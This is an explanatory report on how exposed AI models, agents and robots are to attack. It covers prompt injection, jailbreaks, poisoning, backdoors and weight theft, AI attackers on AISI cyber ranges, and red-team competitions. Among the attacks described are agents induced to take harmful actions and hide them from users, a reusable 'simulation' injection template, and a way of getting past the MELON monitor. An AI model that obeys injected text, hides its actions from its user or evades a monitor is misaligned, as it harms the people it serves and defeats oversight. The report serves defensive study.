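# How exposed AI systems and autonomous devices are to attack

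## What exposure means and where AI systems and devices can be attacked

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on AI models, on the data, software and companies behind them, and on the machines that act on their output. AI models run on ordinary computers, so a stolen password or a flaw in a web server endangers them as it would any other program. Newer attacks exploit machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that researchers had found ways to corrupt the training data of worm detectors by 2006 and of spam filters by 2008. It lists more than 11,000 papers on such attacks between 2021 and July 2024. Language models can now control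 robots and use tools such as browsers and command lines, so a successful attack can move a machine or send an email.

### The basic terms

Whether something counts as a vulnerability depends on what the system's owner wants to forbid. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause may be a programming error, a setting or a design decision. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a DNS server, a machine that looks up internet addresses. Letting anyone query the server is a vulnerability if the owner meant it for one office, but not if the owner runs it as a public service. Some policies don't need to be written down, such as the expectation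 that software for managing secret keys will keep them secret.

An exploit is a method that uses a vulnerability to do what the policy forbids. A compromise occurs when an exploit gives an attacker control, data or influence that the owner did not allow. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The attack surface is every point where an outsider can send input to the system or touch it.

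Exposure is how likely a system is to be compromised, given its weaknesses, who can reach them and who is trying to exploit them. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About System Exposure* uses the word more narrowly, for the part of the attack surface that outsiders can reach, and grades it as small, controlled or open. Owners who do not know where a device sits or who controls access to it should assume its exposure is open.

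A count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of exposure. If a robot carries an old software library with forty known flaws, all in a feature that the rest of its software never uses, CERT/CC would rate that exposure as small because nothing from outside can reach the faulty code. By contrast, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a single omission that exposed every robot made by the company Yarbo. Yarbo's cloud service did not check whether a logged-in user owned the robot in question, so anyone with valid credentials could read data from any Yarbo robot in the world and send it commands.

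US federal agencies now have to reason this way. In June 2026 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered them to rank security updates by whether the device faces the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

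Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and defences. It never reaches zero if Spring is right that modern software always contains more vulnerabilities to find.

### The layers of a delivery robot

*Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), written by the head of Avride's delivery robot business, describes how the company's robots work. Avride has hundreds of them on city pavements. Each robot steers itself using onboard sensors and neural networks. Every few seconds, it also blurs the faces and number plates in a camera snapshot and sends the picture to a cloud service. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, then compares the scene with a written description of situations to watch for, such as an active crime scene. If the model flags one, a remote assistant can look at the live video. Avride is not committed to a single model supplier.

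An attacker could start at any of six layers of a robot built on this plan.

Anyone on the pavement can reach a delivery robot's sensors. People have kicked, beaten and defaced delivery robots, which is a crude form of disruption, as The Business Times (2026) reports in *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*. A subtler attacker can put something in front of the camera to change what the robot does, or target its recordings. These recordings may include biometric data, which lawsuits in Chicago accuse Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics of collecting without consent, according to Ofonagoro's *Chicago's Food Delivery Robots Face Lawsuits Over Facial Data Collection* (2026).

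An attacker who targets the model may want to control its output or copy its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Avride does not let its cloud model steer the robot, because the delay and the dependence on a network connection would be unsafe. An attacker who controlled the cloud model's output could hide an emergency from the remote assistants or flood them with false alarms, but could not use it to drive the robot into traffic.

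The surrounding software includes the operating system, the wireless links and the code that installs updates. A flaw in this software can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Researchers found a flaw in the wireless set-up of robots from the Chinese maker Unitree that would let an infected robot infect others nearby, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

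Attackers can tamper with training data and software packages before the robot reaches the street, so that the maker itself installs their changes. AI systems carry the usual risks of third-party software, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and also depend on data, models and plug-ins that others produced. These dependencies make up the system's supply chain. Avride, for example, saves rare scenes from its delivery robots' cameras for labelling and training, so a passer-by who staged the right scene often enough might, in principle, get it into a later model's training set.

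A single flaw in the cloud accounts can expose a whole fleet. In August 2025 a researcher found that the servers of Pudu Robotics, whose robots carry food in restaurants and medicine in hospitals, checked that whoever sent a command had logged in, but not whether they had the right to control that robot. INCIBE later recorded much the same omission at Yarbo. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) lists what an attacker could have done at Pudu, from cancelling a restaurant's deliveries at rush hour to holding a whole fleet to ransom.

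Attackers can also go through the maker's staff and contractors. Avride's remote assistants can open a robot's live video. Jones (2026) reports in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* that Coco's earlier robots relied on remote human drivers. An attacker who steals a driver's login or bribes the driver gets the driver's view and controls without breaking any software. An engineer's account may also give access to the training data and the weights.

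### Attacks aimed at the model

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user who types the prompt, and any harm usually falls on somebody else. Jailbreaks matter most for public chatbots. A robot like Avride's has no text box for strangers to type in, so they would have to attack it through its camera.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads on another person's behalf. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains text, hidden from the recruiter, telling the model to approve the candidate. For a system operating on the street, the instructions could be on a poster. The danger is greater with AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a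 command line, because the attacker may be able to use those tools.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model produces a wrong output. It doesn't need to contain an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed-limit signs, and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. An image classifier separates categories with boundaries in a space that has at least one dimension per pixel, so tiny changes to many pixels can together move an image across a boundary.

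In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a square of white pixels in an image. Ordinary tests miss it because ordinary inputs lack the trigger, and some backdoors have survived further training meant to make the model safe. Journalists also use "backdoor" to mean a hidden way into a device. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) concerns a web service that let outsiders watch live camera feeds from Unitree robot dogs without logging in, not behaviour trained into a model.

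Weight theft means copying the files that hold a model's learned numbers, either by breaking into the developer or its cloud provider or with help from an insider. The thief can then run the model without the owner's monitoring, retrain it to drop its refusals, and search it for weaknesses that the original shares. Querying the model is a much less effective way to copy it. Vassilev and colleagues report that queries cannot produce an exact copy, and that producing even a functional equivalent generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation. However, researchers have used queries to recover one layer of some commercial language models, along with the models' internal width.

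### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form so that the database will run them. Well-built applications prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves gaps for the visitor's entries, and the database cannot run anything in those gaps as a command.

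Nothing in a language model corresponds to the gap. The model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *s* stand for the developer's instructions, *u* for the user's request and *d* for the web page or document that the model is to read. The model computes

P(next token | *s* + *u* + *d*),

where the plus signs mean only that one text follows another. It adds a token to the end and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Attention, the mechanism by which each position in the sequence draws on the others, does not distinguish instructions from untrusted data, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains. Developers can put markers around *d*, and they can train the model to give *s* priority. Both measures shift the probabilities. Neither rules out that a sentence inside *d* will act on the next token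 as a sentence inside *s* would. Nor can developers simply cut off the influence of *d*, since *d* is what the user wants the model to read.

Specialists agree on this cause but disagree about the comparison with databases. Vassilev and colleagues call the flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix, which may never exist. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can trick into using privileges they lack. On that view, developers should limit the damage by giving a model no more privileges than a stranger has while it processes that stranger's text. Avride's arrangement comes fairly close to this, since the cloud model's job is to request human review.

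David C seems to be right about the models now in use, though some researchers are trying to build in a boundary between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that represents data tokens differently from instruction tokens inside the model, and reports clearer separation and more resistance to injection. The tests used single exchanges, and the improvement is partial. Low attack success rates also need careful interpretation. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a model may avoid a planted instruction by ignoring text that its task required it to process as data. For example, a robot whose model ignored all writing in the street would be safe from hostile posters but would also miss a sign warning of wet cement.

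### Who attacks

Curious amateurs with public tools and little money can sometimes gain control of other people's devices. In an incident that became public in February 2026, one man accidentally gained control of about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. According to a post quoted in the article, he controlled more than 10,000, including their microphones and cameras. AI coding tools add to the number of amateurs who can mount attacks by helping people with less technical knowledge exploit software flaws.

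A criminal group repeats whatever makes money, so it tends to seek ransom or data it can sell. An insider may have no special skill but starts with a login, a badge or the knowledge of where the weights are. A state can spend years on one target, buy zero-days, tamper with suppliers and recruit insiders, so the grades of attacker overlap at the top. It may also want things no criminal could sell, such as lasting surveillance through other countries' devices. The research organisation RAND ranks defences on a similar scale, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against the top operations of the most capable states.

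### Kinds of evidence

Every kind of evidence about exposure has a bias. Tests of attackers, human or AI, often run on practice networks where no defender is watching, so they tend to overstate what attackers can do. Red-team trials, in which people attack a system with permission, can understate it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may underestimate what somebody with more time, resources or luck would find. Poisoning experiments give the researcher control over training data that a real attacker would first have to gain. Device teardowns favour machines that are easy to buy, and researchers have little reason to publish the ones they failed to break. Scans and traffic records cover only what faces the internet and what the instruments can recognise. Lists of exploited flaws lag behind the attackers, and *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that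 the federal guidance does not deal with flaws already in use before they reach the official list. Case reports depend on what the person writing them knows and chooses to include. BobDaHacker first wrote that Pudu had ignored weeks of warnings. Five days later, after meeting the company, BobDaHacker published a correction saying that the first emails had never reached the people who could act on them. The breach histories of large organisations leave out the break-ins that nobody noticed and many that the victim had no duty to disclose, so their totals are best read as a minimum.

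## How attackers search for weaknesses, and what tests of AI attackers have measured

Attackers usually try the easiest methods first. A password left in public code can give the same access as a zero-day that took months to find, so laborious methods are worth the effort mainly against targets that have already fixed the easy mistakes.

### Methods of finding weaknesses

A scanner tries to connect to every address in a range and records which ones respond. The response often shows which software and version is running, and the attacker can look these up in public lists of known flaws. The tools are free, a beginner can learn them in a day, and one machine with a fast connection can check most of the internet for a single service in about an hour.

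Searching for credentials takes little more skill. People leave passwords and access keys in public code and phone apps, and they forget to change default passwords. In August 2026 CISA published the results of an exercise in which its red team attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure. One, a government services body, still had default passwords on several built-in accounts of a web application, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The team used those accounts to send phishing emails from an internal address. Once inside, it found unencrypted passwords on an administrator's workstation and cloud keys with no expiry date.

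Reading source code takes far more work. The reader follows an outsider's input through the program and looks for a point where the code uses it without checking it. A specialist may need weeks to read a large program, but can find logic errors that don't cause a crash, such as the missing ownership checks at Pudu and Yarbo. AI has greatly reduced the work required. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

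Fuzzing looks for flaws by automatically running a program on many inputs, rather than by reading its code. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as valid image files. It picks one, changes it slightly, runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times a second.

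A fuzzer works much faster if it keeps inputs that partly succeed. Suppose a program reads a file only if it begins with four particular bytes. A random guess has one chance in 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, and a fuzzer that is changing the right byte needs about 256 tries for each, or roughly 1,000 in all. The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once. A specialist may spend days or weeks connecting a fuzzer to its target, but after that the search mainly takes computer time. Fuzzing is poor at finding flaws that produce no visible failure. For example, a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have found nothing wrong with Yarbo's cloud service.

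To study a device, an attacker needs its firmware, the software stored on its chips. Some makers offer it as a download. Otherwise the attacker can buy a unit and try to read the memory chip directly. The firmware may contain a password or key that every unit shares, so firmware from one unit can expose the whole product line. Getting and analysing the firmware can take a practised person an afternoon, or months if the maker encrypted it. Much of that time goes on reverse engineering, working out from machine code what a program does. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today.

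Comparing a patched program with the old version is quicker still, because the maker has already found the flaw. The attacker looks at what changed and works out what the change prevents. Anyone can read the changed lines of open-source software, but for closed software a specialist has to compare the machine code, which takes hours or days. The method works only against owners who haven't yet installed the patch.

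Automated searches for jailbreaks use a loop much like a fuzzer's. One program generates variants of a prompt, another scores how close each answer comes to what the developer forbade, and the best variants go into the next round. An attacker who has the model's weights can also calculate which changes to the prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, while one without the weights has to pay to send queries. Designing such a search takes research skill, but anyone can copy a prompt that works. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests) against the best-defended systems.

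### AI attackers on simulated networks

AISI's simpler tests of AI attackers are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

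Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real intruder has to chain many steps together. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network to which the attacker already has access. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, but a newer version of the model succeeded. A model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range, in the autumn.

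| Model | Range | Complete takeovers | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
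| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Mythos Preview's rise from three to six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones may be luck, because a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce three successes in ten. The jump on Zero Energy, from no successes to success every time, is too large to be luck.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that this one had no deliberately planted route. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate Windows domains,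 for corporate work, management and research, with signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection software. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI gave them only the objective of recovering the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research domain's main administrator account.

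Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research. They formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such research in its earlier ranges.

Several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a comparable real network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. The protection software ran, but nobody was there to respond to it. AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because the set worked poorly in the simulation. The machines' patches dated from before September 2026. Most seriously, an error in the router's settings let the models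 disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the models could break in from outside.

That error was a vulnerability by CERT/CC's definition, and specialists who had spent five months on a small network failed to notice it. Most companies run larger networks with less care. Unlike Zero Energy, they also have employees to deceive and forgotten old machines to exploit. But Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services that most companies rely on for logins and security. Zorz adds that AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

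Twelve runs on one network make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded there by luck, but they don't show what share of other hardened networks it would defeat. A test by the security company Irregular covers more varied targets, including real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ratings of difficulty poorly predict which challenges a model will fail.

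OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it meets either of two tests. The first is developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level. Zero Energy fits the second test well but is weak evidence on the first, because it simulated a single company.

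Safeguards offer no protection against someone who can download a model's weights and retrain it. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, attackers could have an unguarded equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. But AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the closed models' more recent jumps.

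### What a test without defenders leaves out

A range without defenders can show that a route through a network exists, that a model can find it unaided, and roughly what the attempt costs, but not whether someone would have noticed the model before it finished. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so the models had no incentive to avoid detection.

Detection matters more in a long attack. Suppose each of *n* steps has the same independent chance *p* of provoking a response that ends the attack. An attacker who would otherwise succeed then finishes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, that is 72% if *p* is 1%, 19% if it is 5%, and 3% if it is 10%. Real steps are not equally likely to be detected, and an intruder who loses access to one machine may still control another. But a model that always succeeds against an unmonitored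 network could still fail most of the time against a monitored one. At $168 a run, though, its operator could afford to try many companies.

In the CISA exercise, the red team used the same methods against both organisations at the same time, but the defenders responded very differently. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the red team gained control of the Windows domain at both. One security team took infected machines off the network within 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other never responded, because it missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones, and the attackers read its email to check whether anyone had noticed them. Zero Energy, with its unattended protection software, therefore fairly represents some real networks. For a company that reacts within minutes, AISI's results are closer to a worst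 case.

### What Mythos Preview found in real software

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use its Mythos Preview model to search for vulnerabilities in software that people use, before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' totals, because companies often fix their own code without announcing it.

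The open-source results are easier to check. By May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of the flaws high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

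By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the rival counts, reports that outside firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% valid. Maintainers in 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629, which is 12% of the reports and 1.7% of all findings. The security company VulnCheck counts only the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The figure of 629 is the better measure of repairs because it includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to Anthropic.

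The 94.2% is less impressive than it looks because it covers only the sixth of the findings that outside firms had checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers declined to fix as valid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck links those reports to a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so they probably understate the quality of the findings that outside firms had vetted.

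Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that developers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. Recency is a weaker explanation now, at least for the oldest reports. Overloaded maintainers seem to be the main reason, because checking and repairing a flaw still takes human time, while finding one no longer does.

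VulnCheck has also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 by early November, and knows of only two that attackers have used. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but few attacks would also be expected if reporting flaws privately gave developers time to fix them first. The risk also does not depend on Mythos Preview alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

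One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but a robot or other device with the old version stays vulnerable until its maker issues an update and the owner installs it.

### The time from disclosure to attack

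A patch protects the systems that install it, but it also shows attackers where to find the flaw in systems that haven't. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days for flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample before a patch existed, so prompt updating could not have stopped those first attacks.

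The five-day average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it does not mean that they exploit a typical flaw within a week. Even for those flaws, the average may be too long, since the first attack detected may not be the first that occurred. It also predates every model in AISI's range tests. If a model can do a day's reverse engineering in ten minutes, comparing old and new versions of the software should no longer delay attackers for long.

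Five days is short compared with the software industry's usual timetable for disclosing flaws. Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic plans to cut its period to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period gives attackers less time to find the same flaw while it is still secret, but it also gives maintainers less time to repair it. In May, Anthropic said repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. CISA's shortest deadline for federal agencies is shorter than Mandiant's average, but its longest is not.

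## Red-team trials against AI models and agents

Much of the public evidence on how well AI models resist attack comes from competitions in which people try to break them for prize money. The organisers record failed attacks as well as successful ones, but the success rate depends heavily on what they count as an attempt, what they count as a success and how much they tell attackers beforehand.

### The 2025 agent challenge

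Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, held the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, each of which gave the model tools and rules. In one job, the model was a shopping assistant whose instructions gave the customer's age as 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. An automated judge decided whether each attack had worked, and participants could appeal to human experts.

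*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attackers made about 1.8 million attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour from AI models, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and the attackers elicited every type of forbidden behaviour.

Participants could type to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a log entry. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The overall success rate was 12.7% per session, nearly four times the rate per attempt, probably because a session can contain several attempts. The higher success rate of indirect attacks is a particular problem for agents, because a company can restrict who types to its agent, but an agent that handles email has to read what strangers send.

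Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. The test measured how quickly a model fails against someone who already has a collection of good attacks, so a beginner would need longer.

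Bigger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but its resistance to attack did not improve in proportion.

### The 2026 competition in hidden instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which allowed only indirect attacks and added a requirement that the user not notice them. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for $40,000 in prizes.

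Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless. The attacker could write one piece of text that the agent was about to read, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and then answer the user without revealing it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary the user had requested.

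Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored whether the final answer concealed it. Seven scenarios required only the action, so a small share of the successes did not require concealment.

The participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The rates for Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Across all the models, ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attackers succeeded against Kimi K2 only about half as often.

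### What the rates measure

An attempt in this competition was one try at one model in one scenario. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, about a quarter of all attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

Neither percentage is the chance that a given system will be compromised. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, but they beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37. A company using Opus 4.5 in one of those 13 scenarios would have had a weakness that a determined attacker could find, though it might not have had one in the other 24. The pooled rate averages over both kinds of scenario, 13 models of very different strength, and participants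 of very different skill. It also doesn't account for how many times an attacker will try, and one person's repeated attempts are not independent.

The similarity between the 3.4% from 2025 and the 3.2% from 2026 is not evidence that nothing changed in a year, because the second competition used newer models, dropped direct attacks and required concealment.

Attackers in the 2026 competition could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the measured success rates as an upper bound on how often such attacks would work.

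Two features of the design, however, lowered the reported success rates. Attackers had a single exchange with the agent and could not follow up. The concealment rule also excluded many attacks that did real harm, although a thief who wants one bank transfer may not care whether the victim finds out a minute later. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of these also passed the concealment check on its answer. For Opus 4.5 the share that passed was 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

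The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those without it. This may have made some of them look more vulnerable than they are in use. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

### Retests on other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over from one model to another. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against the Chinese model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

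Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks able to beat a strong model exploit something basic in how all these models follow instructions. This fits the lack of any firm boundary between instructions and data, but 44 attacks are weak evidence for the conclusion. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 58%. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, so some of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may have started as attacks on weaker models. Even so, an attacker who can't query the target freely can practise on another model and still have a fair chance of success.

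One participant wrote a template that presented the exchange as a simulation and the attacker's text as its control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three most widely effective templates also came from a single participant. Even the most successful of the 27 general tactics that the organisers identified, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, not much above the average for all attempts. Skilled individuals seem to matter more than the choice of tactic, and anyone can reuse a template once its author shares it.

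Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end of the competition. This steady rate shows that attackers could go on breaking the models for as long as they kept trying, which is what matters to a defender. It doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. An old attack with a word changed counted as a new one, so successes could keep rising even if the attackers had found only a small number of weaknesses.

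### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers and researchers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and have often reported near-zero attack success rates. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated searches not adapted to the defence. When the researchers let the attacker adapt to each defence, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

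The automated attacks proposed, scored and improved prompts in a loop, as jailbreak searches do. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising prompts in each round. In another, the attacking model was retrained after each round to favour the prompts that had come closest to succeeding. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
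|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model blocks suspicious text | over 90% |
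| PIGuard | A separate model blocks suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Those earlier figures were accurate for the attacks tested, but they were almost no guide to how often an attacker who had seen the defence would succeed.

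MELON is a defence meant to detect malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, but attackers who knew how it worked bypassed it. After the agent's normal run, MELON runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as coming from the material and raises an alarm. The attackers wrote instructions that told the model to ignore them whenever it was only summarising, so the second run did not repeat the action and MELON raised no alarm.

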